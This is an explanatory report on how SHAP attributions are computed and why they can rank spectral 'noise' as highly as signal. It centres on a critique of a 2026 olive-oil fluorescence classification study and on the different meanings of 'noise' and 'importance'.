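# Why SHAP Attributions Can Assign More Importance to Noise than to Signal in High-Dimensional Data

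## What SHAP computes

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, explains the output of a machine-learning model one example at a time. It divides the output among the model's inputs, giving each a positive or negative number in the same units as the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method and took its rule of division from the Shapley value, a way of sharing a joint payoff that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. On data with hundreds or thousands of inputs, such as optical spectra and photographs, SHAP sometimes gives at least as much credit to regions that specialists regard as noise as to those they regard as signal, though whether this is an error depends on what the numbers measure.

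A classifier is a model that sorts examples into classes. Its score function $f$ takes an example $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a score for each class, and the model picks the class with the highest score. The score may be a probability or the raw quantity (often the log-odds) that the model converts into a probability. Each $x_i$ is an input, which most of the literature calls a feature. An input might be a patient's age or blood pressure, the light intensity at one wavelength of a spectrum, or the brightness of one pixel in an image. For spectra and images, $d$ easily reaches the thousands. SHAP explains the score for one class by assigning a number $\phi_i$ to each input $x_i$. These numbers form an attribution map when they are plotted at the positions of their inputs, along the wavelength axis or over the image.

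### Sharing out a payoff

Shapley's problem concerned games in which players cooperate. A function $v$ gives the payoff $v(S)$ that any group of players $S$ would earn on its own. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up for work. It is difficult to determine how much of the profit is due to each employee, because an employee's contribution depends on who else is already there.

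Shapley's answer is to let the players arrive one at a time, note how much the payoff rises when player $i$ walks in, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

In this formula $\pi$ runs over all $d!$ orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in order $\pi$. Many orders put the same set $S$ ahead of $i$, exactly $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of them, so one can collect those terms and write the same quantity as a sum over sets:

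$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. This second form is the one that most papers print.

To apply this to a classifier, treat the inputs as players and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the inputs in $S$ are known. A model cannot normally run with inputs missing, so something has to stand in for the unknown ones. The simplest choice is a fixed reference example. Take a model with three inputs, A, B and C, each equal to 0 or 1, and the score

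$$f = 2 + 4a + 3b + 6bc$$

The example to explain is $(1, 1, 1)$, which scores 15, and any unknown input takes the value 0. With nothing known the score is 2. Knowing A alone raises it to 6, knowing B alone raises it to 5, and knowing C alone leaves it at 2, because C matters only in combination with B. The pairs score 9 (A and B), 6 (A and C) and 11 (B and C). The six orders of arrival then give:

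| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 3 |

C adds nothing by itself but still receives 3 points. The term $6bc$ contributes only when both B and C are present, so whichever is added later receives all 6 points, and each comes later in three of the six orders. The set formula also gives C 3 points, because C adds 6 to the set {B}, with weight 1/6, and 6 to the set {A, B}, with weight 1/3.

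### What stands in for an unknown input

A single reference example is somewhat arbitrary, since zero may mean something different for each input, so SHAP usually averages over many possible replacements. The value function defines the model's output when only some inputs are known, and most of the literature uses one of two versions.

Interventional SHAP draws the unknown inputs from a set of background examples, whatever the values of the known ones:

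$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

In practice a program takes the example's own values for the inputs in $S$, pastes in the remaining values from a background example, runs the model on the hybrid, and averages the scores over all background examples. Conditional SHAP draws the unknown inputs from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

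Either way, the payoff with nothing known, $v(\varnothing)$, is the model's average output, which SHAP users call the base value.

The two rules agree when the inputs are independent, but can differ considerably when they are not. Suppose two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with even odds, and the score is $x_1 + 3x_2$. The example $(1,1)$ scores 4 and the average is 2, so there are 2 points to divide. Under the interventional rule, learning that $x_1 = 1$ leaves the average of $x_2$ at one half, so $x_1$ gets 0.5 points and $x_2$ gets 1.5, in proportion to their weights. Under the conditional rule, learning either input also reveals the other, so the input learned first gets both points. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 1. Conditional SHAP can even give credit to an input that the model ignores, if that input is correlated with one the model uses. Interventional SHAP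 does not do this, but it runs the model on combinations of values that could never occur, such as a patient with one person's weight and another's body mass index.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they assumed independent inputs and used the interventional rule as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional rule is the right concept, because the question is how the output responds when someone sets an input of the program to a given value, and setting one input does not change the others. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommended the interventional rule for learning about a particular model and the conditional rule for learning about the data.

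The interventional rule is more practical. The obvious way to estimate a conditional average is to find examples that match the known inputs, but as Chen, Covert and colleagues point out, very few people in any dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall. Matching several hundred wavelengths at once is practically impossible, so conditional SHAP needs a second model to estimate how the inputs depend on each other, and any errors in that model carry over into the map. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common one.

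### Four properties

People often justify SHAP by citing the properties of the Shapley value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the four classical ones.

Efficiency means that the values for one example add up to its score minus the average score:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

In each row of the table above, each input's gain starts where the previous one stopped, so the gains add up to 15 − 2 = 13. Their averages therefore also add up to 13 (4 + 6 + 3). This total doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A model with a thousand inputs and the same scores would also have 13 points to divide among them.

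Symmetry means that two inputs receive equal values if they add the same amount to every set of the other inputs. The null-player property means that an input receives zero if it adds nothing to any set. Additivity means that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of their values. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so by additivity its SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values.

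Shapley proved that only one rule has all four properties. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games, in each of which some group earns one point if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In each simple game, players outside the group get nothing by the null-player property, and the members split the point evenly by symmetry and efficiency. Each player's payout in the original game is then the weighted sum of these payouts, by additivity. The worked example was already in this form, with 4 points for A, 3 for B, and 6 for B and C jointly.

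These guarantees apply to the game, which is not quite the same as the model. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which the score is $x_1 + x_2$ and each input is independently either 1 or 2. The first input equals 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. At the point $(2,2)$, the SHAP values are $1-p$ and $1-q$. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.1, the second input gets nine times the credit of the first, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi considered this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the input whose value is further from its average moves the output further from the output's average. That seems right, but it means that a SHAP value always reflects the background data as well as the model.

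### The linear case

For a linear model the calculation collapses to one line. Let the score be $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of input $j$ in the background data. Replacing the unknown inputs by random draws and averaging gives

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j\in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j\notin S} w_j \mu_j$$

When input $i$ arrives, the term $w_i\mu_i$ turns into $w_i x_i$ and nothing else changes. The gain is the same whichever inputs came before, so averaging over the orders has no effect:

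$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

For a linear model with independent inputs, both value functions give each input a SHAP value equal to its weight times its deviation from its mean. The interventional value function also gives this result when inputs are correlated, because the average of a linear function depends only on the means. The base value is $b + \sum_j w_j\mu_j$. Lundberg and Lee give it as $b$ alone, which is correct only if the weighted means sum to zero. In an example from Chen, Janizek and colleagues, the weights are 1, 2 and 3 and the inputs are independent with mean zero, so the SHAP values at $(1,1,1)$ are 1, 2 and 3.

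An input whose value equals its mean receives zero attribution, however large its weight. Any other input with a non-zero weight receives a non-zero attribution, and the formula is the same whether the input differs from its mean because of the sample's class or because of random noise in the detector.

### Computing the values

With $d$ inputs, the set formula requires the payoff of all $2^d$ possible sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. A spectrum with a thousand wavelengths has roughly $10^{301}$ sets, so everyone who explains a model with that many inputs uses a shortcut.

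KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the original paper, works with any model. It draws a random collection of sets, estimates the payoff of each by filling in the unknown inputs from the background data, and then fits a linear regression that predicts the payoff from which inputs were present. A set of size $|S|$ counts in the regression with weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

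which is largest for sets that contain almost nothing or almost everything. With these weights, and with all sets included, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With only a sample of sets they are estimates, and they carry random error. Chen, Covert and colleagues checked how this error behaves by taking a diabetes dataset with 10 inputs and padding it with 100 more that had no effect on the model. The padding slowed the convergence of the estimates. KernelSHAP also forces its values to satisfy efficiency, so an estimate that is too high for one input must be offset by estimates that are too low elsewhere. On a spectrum with a small sampling budget, some of the visible texture in the map may therefore be sampling error.

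TreeExplainer avoids sampling. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Explainable AI for Trees* for decision trees and for models made of many trees, such as random forests. A tree sends each example down a path of threshold questions to a leaf, and every leaf holds a fixed output. Each path involves only a few inputs, so the algorithm can compute the exact values leaf by leaf without enumerating every set of inputs. Its interventional mode needs background data. Its "path-dependent" mode needs none and weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it. Chen, Covert and colleagues class the path-dependent mode as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the "auto" setting picks the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Two analysts can therefore get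 different attributions from the same forest without choosing to. The units also vary by model. For a random forest from scikit-learn, the values add up to a class probability, while for XGBoost's boosted trees they add up to log-odds by default.

GradientSHAP is a common choice for neural networks. It is based on expected gradients, a method that *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced. It draws a background example $x'$, picks a random point on the straight line between $x'$ and $x$, and computes the gradient there, or the rate at which the score changes with each input. It multiplies each component of the gradient by the difference $x_i - x'_i$ and averages the results over many draws. For a linear model, the gradient is always $w_i$ and the average difference is $x_i - \mu_i$, so GradientSHAP reproduces the linear formula. For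 other networks it is an approximation, because it averages a path-based attribution called Integrated Gradients, which Janzing and colleagues note does not generally equal the Shapley value.

### From single explanations to a ranking

All of this concerns one example. To say which inputs matter to a model overall, users compute SHAP values for many examples, drop the signs and take the average:

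$$I_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|$$

Mean absolute SHAP is the average absolute value of an input's SHAP values over a dataset, and the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* uses it as the definition of global importance. Absolute values are needed because SHAP values measure deviations from an average, so positive and negative values can cancel. In the linear case, each input's SHAP values average to exactly zero over the background data. Their mean absolute value is the size of the weight times the input's average distance from its mean, or about $0.8\,|w_i|\,\sigma_i$ for a normally distributed input with standard deviation $\sigma_i$.

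Lundberg and colleagues warn that averaging absolute SHAP values merges how large an effect is with how common it is. An input that shifts the score of one patient in a hundred by 10 points has the same mean absolute SHAP value as one that shifts every patient's score by 0.1. In their mortality model, some medical tests with low global importance mattered a great deal for particular people. Dropping the signs also breaks efficiency. Positive and negative contributions no longer cancel, so the mean absolute values across a region can add up to more than the region as a block ever contributes to the score.

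### Where the true label comes in

SHAP computes its values from the model, the example and the background data, without using the example's true class. Labels affect these values only through the model's training. Shuffling the test labels would therefore leave every map unchanged. When the model misclassifies a sample, the SHAP values still add up to the model's incorrect score. A model trained on random labels would still produce maps that satisfy all four properties.

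Janzing and colleagues likewise specify that the quantity being explained is the system's output, not a property of the external world. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes confusing the two as one case of a wider confusion about importance. An input may change the fitted function, be statistically associated with the outcome, improve predictions of it, or cause it, and it can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. Interventional SHAP concerns whether an input changes the fitted function.

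Some versions do use labels, by making the payoff the model's error instead of its score. SAGE, a relative of SHAP that Sarpong and Commey describe, does this over a whole dataset, and TreeExplainer can do it for single examples. Lundberg and colleagues tested the latter on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the change, but the SHAP values of the error for the room 6 input showed when the swap began. An ordinary SHAP map has no comparable way to show that an input has started to make the predictions worse, because an input gets credit for moving the score even when it moves it in the wrong direction.

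## The olive-oil experiment and the "interpretability paradox"

Spectroscopists often use SHAP to check whether a classifier relies on the chemistry of a sample. In *The infinite-dimensional nature of spectroscopy and why models succeed, fail, and mislead* (*Analyst*, April 2026), Michelucci and Venturini trained random forests to distinguish grades of olive oil by the light the oils emit. SHAP gave a part of the spectrum that they regard as noise about as much importance as the main peaks, or more. They call this the "interpretability paradox" in a table of results, but they do not define the phrase or use it anywhere else in the article.

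### The oils and the spectra

A fluorescent substance absorbs light and re-emits it at a longer wavelength. Olive oil does this mainly because it contains chlorophyll and related pigments, which glow red. Venturini, Sperti and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Spanish Olive Oil Quality with a Miniaturized Low-Cost Fluorescence Sensor*, built a small, cheap device to measure this glow. A lamp shines near-ultraviolet light (395 nm) on a vial of oil, and a spectrometer at right angles to the beam spreads the emerging light over a row of 1,024 detector pixels. Each measurement takes a second and yields 1,024 intensities, with a strong peak near 678 nm and a weaker, broader one near 720 nm.

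The oils came from one producer in the province of Granada, who had graded them as extra virgin (the best), virgin or lampante (the worst). Some of the lamp's light scatters off the vial and oil into the spectrometer. This light forms a clear peak for extra virgin and virgin oils but is almost absent for lampante, which absorbs more blue and ultraviolet light. A model could recognise lampante by this peak alone, so Michelucci and Venturini deleted the band from 380 to 420 nm. They divide the spectrum into five regions. The pixel numbers below are calculated from the calibration formula published with the data in *Dataset of Fluorescence Spectra and Chemical Parameters of Olive Oils* (Venturini, Sperti and colleagues, 2023).

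| Wavelength | Detector pixels | Content, according to Michelucci and Venturini |
|---|---|---|
| 337–380 nm | 0–93 | Only noise |
| 380–420 nm | 94–181 | Scattered lamp light (deleted) |
| 420–630 nm | 182–626 | Very weak fluorescence, mainly from oxidation products |
| 630–775 nm | 627–924 | The strongest fluorescence, from chlorophylls |
| 775–800 nm | 925–975 | The tail of the main peak |

### Accuracy without the peaks

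Michelucci and Venturini trained forests of 100 trees on two tasks. The first was to tell extra virgin oil from lampante, whose spectra differ visibly, and the second was to tell extra virgin from virgin, which is harder. They measured accuracy by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means training on all samples except one, testing on that one, and repeating this for every sample.

| Input to the forest | Extra virgin vs lampante | Extra virgin vs virgin |
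|---|---|---|
| None (always answer "extra virgin") | 63% | 60% |
| Full spectrum without the lamp band | 90% | 80% |
| Full spectrum, one shuffle shared by all spectra | 82% | 81% |
| Full spectrum, a separate shuffle for each spectrum | about 60% | about 60% |
| 15 to 20 random pixels from the first 50 | over 80% | over 80% |
| A window covering pixels 0 to 400 | about 80% | about 80% |

The shared shuffle puts the pixels of every spectrum in the same random order, while the separate shuffles use a new random order for each spectrum. For the fifth row, Michelucci and Venturini drew between 2 and 35 pixels at random from the first 50, with 20 draws for each number, and accuracy rose steeply with the number of pixels. The accuracies they report are not entirely consistent, since their summary table gives more than 85% for 15 to 20 pixels, while the caption to the plot mentions accuracies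 above 80–90%.

For the last row, they cut the spectrum into windows of 20, 50, 200 or 400 pixels and trained a forest on each window alone. Within pixels 0 to 400, forests trained on windows of 20 or 50 pixels already reached roughly 70–80% accuracy. With 400-pixel windows, accuracy was about 80% everywhere along the detector.

For the SHAP experiment, they trained a forest on each of the same windows, ran TreeExplainer on the forest, and computed mean absolute SHAP values. They report that with 400-pixel windows, the importance of pixels 0 to 400 is "comparable to, or even exceeds" that of the peaks at pixels 600 to 800 in both tasks. They plot the values in arbitrary units and give no figures for the comparison. They make a stronger claim in the summary table, where they write that SHAP "often" assigns more importance to noise than to peaks.

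### A shortcut that SHAP reports correctly

Michelucci and Venturini argue that the noise differs very slightly between the grades, and that a forest can combine these differences over many pixels until they separate the grades more easily than the peaks do. They support this with simulations of pure noise and with the Feldman–Hájek theorem, which concerns when two distributions become perfectly separable in infinitely many dimensions. On this view, SHAP "correctly identifies these pixels as the primary drivers" of the model's success, and the error would be to interpret the high values as evidence of an undiscovered chemical marker rather than a "statistical shortcut".

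The group had previously taken a different view. In 2021, Venturini and colleagues attributed their classifiers' success to the strong fluorescence between 650 and 750 nm. A year later, in *One-dimensional convolutional neural networks design for fluorescence spectroscopy with prior knowledge*, Venturini, Michelucci and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict an oil's ultraviolet absorbance at 232 nm from spectra taken with the same kind of sensor. The outputs of the network's first layer were largest around the two peaks, and one reached a maximum 44.8 times that of the output covering the rest of the spectrum. They concluded that the network was learning from the underlying chemistry. The old and new results can both be right, since they involve different models, predicted quantities and explanation methods. The size of a first-layer output is also weak evidence that the network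 relies on that part of the spectrum, because later layers can amplify a small output or ignore a large one.

One objection to the 2026 results is that the forests overfit by memorising accidents of their training spectra. Michelucci and Venturini reply that leave-one-out testing measures performance on oils the forest has not seen. They add that accuracy rises with the number of pixels while the number of samples stays fixed, which they take as a sign that the grades differ in those pixels. The first reply is a good defence of the accuracy results, but it doesn't cover the SHAP maps, because Michelucci and Venturini do not say whether they computed the maps on training or held-out spectra.

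They also do not want readers to take the article as a refutation of machine learning in spectroscopy. They expect simpler linear models to be less prone to the effect if constrained to physically plausible features. Their spectra have broad peaks and a large instrumental background. In spectra with denser chemical information, such as infrared spectra of biological tissue, a model may find chemical differences that are more robust than the shortcuts.

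No published reply to the article seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the objections below are this report's own. They are based on the article's methods, the group's earlier papers and some arithmetic.

### Why shuffling cannot show that the peaks go unused

Each split in a decision tree tests the intensity at a single pixel, and the tree does not use which pixels are neighbours. The main peak, at 678 nm, falls on detector pixel 726. If the intensity recorded there is moved to position 12 in every spectrum, training can find the same threshold at the new position and build the same tree.

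A shared shuffle therefore does little more than rerun the forest with a different random seed. A forest that relied entirely on the height of the main peak would do just as well afterwards. Michelucci and Venturini argue that because "a peak cannot exist in a shuffled vector", the model cannot be using the spectra in any chemical sense. Shuffling does destroy the peak's shape, but a forest has no access to that shape even before the shuffle, and the heights are all still there. The test would be informative for a model that depends on the order of the pixels, such as the 2022 network, whose filters each covered 40 adjacent pixels.

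If the two runs are effectively the same experiment, the drop from 90% to 82% on the first task mostly reflects chance variation. Eight percentage points is a large variation when the gap between the baseline and the full-spectrum result is only 27.

The separate shuffles have a different problem. After them, position 12 might hold the peak intensity of one oil, a dark pixel from the next and part of the green spectrum from a third. This removes any difference in noise between the grades that is tied to particular pixels, but it also removes the heights of the peaks, so accuracy would collapse whichever of the two the forest had been using. Michelucci and Venturini call the contrast between the shuffles a "definitive multi-stage proof" that the covariance of non-chemical artefacts (the way their intensities vary together) is mainly responsible for the accuracy. The contrast shows only that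 the forest needs to find the same wavelength in the same place each time, which is also true of a forest that uses chlorophyll.

The experiments with restricted inputs are better evidence. A forest given only the first 50 pixels cannot use the peaks, so if it beats the baseline, those pixels must differ between the grades. These experiments show that the region is enough for a fairly good classifier, but not whether a forest given the whole spectrum uses that region much, which a SHAP map would normally show.

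### Every window had its own forest

The SHAP experiment doesn't resolve it either, because Michelucci and Venturini trained a separate forest for each window. No forest had both pixels 0 to 400 and the peaks as inputs, so SHAP never divided the credit for a single prediction between noise and peaks.

By the efficiency property, each example's SHAP values add up to its score minus the average score. The comparison of extra virgin with lampante includes 12 oils of the first grade and 7 of the second. Suppose a forest gives every extra virgin oil a score of 0.95 for "extra virgin" and every lampante oil 0.05. The average score is 0.62, so the SHAP values must add up to 0.33 for each extra virgin oil and −0.57 for each lampante oil. If a forest trained on noise and a forest trained on peaks both produce these scores, the SHAP values across their windows add up to the same net totals.

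The published maps show mean absolute SHAP, so the relevant quantity is the region total, the sum of mean absolute SHAP over all the inputs in a region. Because it ignores signs, the region total is always at least as large as the average size of the net total. Two windows whose forests score the oils equally well therefore have the same lower limit, but one can have a larger region total merely because more of its positive and negative contributions cancel. Dividing by the number of pixels makes no difference when the windows are equally wide.

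Because the 400-pixel windows all give about 80% accuracy, one would expect roughly equal importance along the whole detector, and Michelucci and Venturini report roughly that. The map largely restates the accuracy results as importance values. It is also very coarse. Deleting the lamp band leaves 936 pixels. If the windows start at pixel 0 and do not overlap, only two complete ones fit, and the second includes 200 pixels before the stretch that Michelucci and Venturini assign to the peaks.

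If the maps come from training spectra, even a useless window could appear important. Common software trains each tree on a random resample of the data and by default lets it grow until it classifies that resample perfectly. With 19 spectra, a given spectrum appears in about 64% of the resamples, and the trees trained on those will classify it correctly even if the inputs are random numbers. The remaining trees can only guess, and their average guess is the same for both grades. The average scores of the two grades would then differ by about 0.64, compared with 1 for a perfect fit, so a window of random numbers would receive nearly two thirds of the largest possible net total. This effect disappears on held-out spectra. Michelucci and Venturini don't give the tree settings, and their forests did predict unseen oils to some extent, so this calculation shows how misleading a map could be but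 doesn't measure the error in theirs.

A more direct test would be to train one forest on the whole spectrum, compute SHAP values for held-out oils, and compare the noise region with the peaks in that single map. The article describes such a forest, the one that scored 90% and 80%, but contains no SHAP map for it.

### How many oils there were

Michelucci and Venturini report 24 oils, but their counts for the three grades (12, 8 and 7) add up to 27. Both totals appear in the group's earlier work. The 2021 study had 27 oils, with the same counts per grade, and the dataset published later has 24 (10 extra virgin, 8 virgin and 6 lampante). The baselines suggest that the 2026 experiments used the larger set, since 63% and 60% match 12 out of 19 and 12 out of 20. With the smaller set, the second baseline would be 10 out of 18, or 56%.

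Both versions contain 20 repeat spectra of every oil. Michelucci and Venturini do not say whether they used all of them, one per oil, or an average. Repeats of the same oil can inflate accuracy considerably if they are split between the training and test data. In 2021, Venturini and colleagues split their 540 spectra at random, so practically every oil they tested also had spectra in the training set, and a random forest of 100 trees classified the three grades with 100% accuracy. In *Physico-chemical properties extraction from the fluorescence spectrum with 1D-convolutional neural networks* (2022), Venturini, Sperti and colleagues avoided this by holding out all 20 spectra of an oil together. The 2026 article describes its test oils as unseen, and its lower accuracies are consistent with that. The 2021 and 2026 accuracies are not directly comparable, though, because the 2021 spectra were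 normalised and still contained the lamp peak.

If there was one spectrum per oil, the 90% accuracy would be 17 out of 19 and the 80% would be 16 out of 20. No whole number of oils gives 82% or 81%, so those figures must be averages over several runs or come from repeat spectra.

In either case there were only 19 or 20 oils. An accuracy of about 80% on the first task corresponds to 15 of 19 correct, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 94%. That interval contains both the 63% baseline and the 90% achieved with the full spectrum. A method with a 63% chance of being right on each oil would get at least 15 of 19 right about one time in nine. Twenty repeats per oil would barely narrow the interval, because they measure reproducibility and add no new oils.

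The error bars in the pixel-count experiment do not address this, because they show the spread over 20 random choices of pixels, all tested on the same oils. The two tasks also share the 12 extra virgin oils, so they aren't independent confirmations of each other. Still, at the upper end of the reported range (90%, or 17 out of 19), a classifier with the baseline success rate would do this well only about 1% of the time. The first 50 pixels therefore probably carry some information about the grade, though how much is very uncertain.

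### Where the noise region ends

Michelucci and Venturini define the noise-only region as 337 to 380 nm, the first 94 pixels, but in the window and SHAP experiments they apply the same label to pixels 0 to 400.

Pixel 400 is at about 522 nm by the calibration formula, or about 564 nm if the researchers renumbered the pixels after deleting the 88 in the lamp band. Renumbering seems more likely because the article places the two peaks at pixels 600 to 800. The peaks fall on detector pixels 726 and 816, which become 638 and 728 after renumbering, and only the second pair is within that range. With renumbering, 306 of the 400 "noise" pixels, about three quarters, belong to the band that the article describes as containing weak fluorescence from oxidation products. Without renumbering, the share is still more than two thirds of the "noise" pixels left after the deletion.

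The group's earlier measurements offer some support for the label. The 2021 study found no significant fluorescence below 650 nm with the 395 nm lamp, and the 2022 study of chemical properties found it only with a second lamp at 365 nm. But both studies judged this by what stands out in a plotted spectrum. The 2026 article argues that differences too faint to see can separate classes when there are enough pixels, and that applies to faint fluorescence as much as to faint noise. Oxidation is also part of what separates good oil from bad, since the peroxide value used in grading measures it, so a forest that picked up traces of oxidation products in these pixels would be using chemical information.

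The experiment on the first 50 pixels avoids this problem. These pixels cover about 338 to 360 nm, which is shorter than the lamp's wavelength, and ordinary fluorescence does not occur there. If the grades differ in these pixels, something other than ordinary fluorescence must be the cause.

One candidate is drift in the detector's dark signal, the reading it gives with no light. The 2026 experiments used raw intensities, which include this signal. A constant dark signal would not help a forest distinguish the oils, because it raises every spectrum equally at a given pixel, but one that changed over time could. The measurements for the 2021 study were all made in a single day. If the oils were measured grade by grade, a slow change in temperature could have given each grade its own offset. Michelucci and Venturini mention acquisition order as a possible source of such differences, but they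 don't report the order they used.

The other candidate is stray lamp light. In their 2022 study of the neural network, Venturini and colleagues found that scattered lamp light was strongest in the extra virgin oils, weaker in the virgin oils and absent in lampante. Deleting 380 to 420 nm removes the lamp's peak, but probably not all of its light. The spectrometer has a resolution of 16 nm, and if it blurs a sharp line into a bell curve of that width, about 9% of the peak height remains at 380 nm. By 360 nm the blur is negligible, so only lamp light scattered inside the instrument could reach the first 50 pixels. Michelucci and Venturini attribute faint patterns in their covariance plots to stray light from the lamp.

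Drift would be an accident of how the group ran the measurements, and it would disappear if someone measured the same oils again in random order. Stray light would remain, because its strength depends on how much light the oil absorbs near 395 nm. The 2022 study attributes this absorption in lampante oil to oxidation products. A forest that used stray light would therefore be relying on a real chemical difference between the grades, even though no substance in the oil emits light in those pixels.

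## What "noise" and "importance" can mean

Michelucci and Venturini call a pixel noise if the plotted spectrum shows no fluorescence there, but they also argue that such pixels differ between the grades of oil. Statisticians normally use "noise" for variation unrelated to the grade. "Importance" is also ambiguous, because an input can change a model's score without making the model more accurate or revealing anything about olive oil. A pixel can therefore be both noise and important if "noise" means "no visible peak" and "important" means "changes the score".

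### Four kinds of noise

Some inputs look like noise because they are irrelevant, meaning they carry no information about the label, alone or together with the other inputs. One example is a faulty pixel that returns random numbers. A model may ignore such a pixel, which is harmless, or fit it by accident, because with 19 oils and hundreds of random pixels, a few pixels will have higher values for one grade by chance.

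A suppressor is also unrelated to the label by itself, but it helps the model cancel a disturbance in other inputs. Suppose the lamp's brightness varies from one measurement to the next. A pixel that records only lamp light would have the same average value for every grade, but dividing the height of the chlorophyll peak by that value would predict the grade better than the height alone.

An artefact input predicts the label in the data, but for a reason the user did not intend. For example, a dark signal would be an artefact if it drifted between measurements of the different grades. Whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on what the user wants. Stray lamp light is an artefact for a chemist who wants to study fluorescence, but perhaps not for a producer who only wants a cheap way to grade oil.

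### Three kinds of importance

An input can be important to the model's output, to the model's accuracy on new samples, or to the real-world process the data are supposed to describe. For the oils, that process is the chemistry that distinguishes the grades.

| Kind of noise | Example in a spectrum | Changes the output? | Improves accuracy on new samples? | Reflects the relevant chemistry? | A high SHAP value would be |
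|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant and unused | A faulty pixel that the forest never splits on | No | No | No | An error in every sense |
| Irrelevant but fitted by accident | A faulty pixel that happened to read higher for extra virgin oils in the training set | Yes | No, it usually does harm | No | Correct about the output, wrong about accuracy and chemistry |
| Suppressor | A pixel that records only the lamp's brightness | Yes | Yes | No | Correct about the output and accuracy, wrong about chemistry |
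| Artefact input | A pixel whose dark signal drifted between grades | Yes | Yes, until someone measures the oils in a different order | No | Correct about the output, correct about accuracy only while the artefact lasts, wrong about chemistry |

Interventional SHAP measures importance to the model's output. By that standard, a high value is an error only in the first row, and this error can't occur when interventional SHAP values are computed exactly. It can occur through sampling error or under the conditional rule, which can credit inputs that the model ignores. In the other three rows the SHAP value is correct, and any mistake comes from interpreting it as a measure of something other than importance to the output.

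### Exact definitions of "not important"

Raskutti and colleagues make these distinctions precise by defining when an input is unimportant, or "null". In their notation, $X_j$ is the input in question, $X_{-j}$ is all the other inputs, and $Y$ is the label. The mutual information $I$ between two quantities is zero exactly when they are independent, and "do" means that someone intervenes to set an input's value.

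| Sense | Input $j$ is null if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for all $x$ | The score never depends on the input |
| Marginal | $I(X_j; Y) = 0$ | By itself, the input carries no information about the label |
| Conditional | $I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$ | The input adds no information once all the others are known |
| Risk-based | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ | The best model without the input has the same expected error as the best model with it |
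| Causal | $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid \text{do}(X_j = b))$ for all $a, b$ | Setting the input to another value would not change the label |

An irrelevant input is null in the marginal, conditional and risk-based senses, and overfitting makes it important only in the functional sense. A suppressor is marginally null but not conditionally null. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with two independent coin flips and a label that is 1 if the flips differ. Neither flip alone helps predict the label, but once one is known, the other determines it.

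Two of the definitions give odd results for spectra. The sensor's 16 nm resolution spreads light of a single wavelength over roughly 34 pixels, so neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information. Each pixel at the top of the chlorophyll peak is close to null in the conditional sense, because its neighbours can replace it. The causal definition is stricter and makes every pixel null, including those in the peaks, because changing the number that a detector records would not turn lampante oil into extra virgin. Spectroscopists usually use a looser definition, in which a wavelength is important if the intensity there reflects a chemical property that differs between the grades.

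For interventional SHAP, the null-player property guarantees that a functionally null input receives a value of zero. An exact non-zero value therefore means that the model's score depends on the input, but it doesn't establish anything about the other four senses. An input that the score depends on can also receive zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel.

Raskutti and colleagues also compared twelve importance methods on data from 461 breast tumours, with 300 molecular measurements each. The methods based on correlation or prediction error spread importance over many inputs, while other methods concentrated it on a few. MinShap, which scores an input by the smallest contribution it makes to any set of the others, gave all 300 inputs zero. A strict enough definition of importance can therefore make every input in data like these unimportant. The researchers link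 this result to redundancy, since the typical measurement had a correlation of about 0.72 with its closest match.

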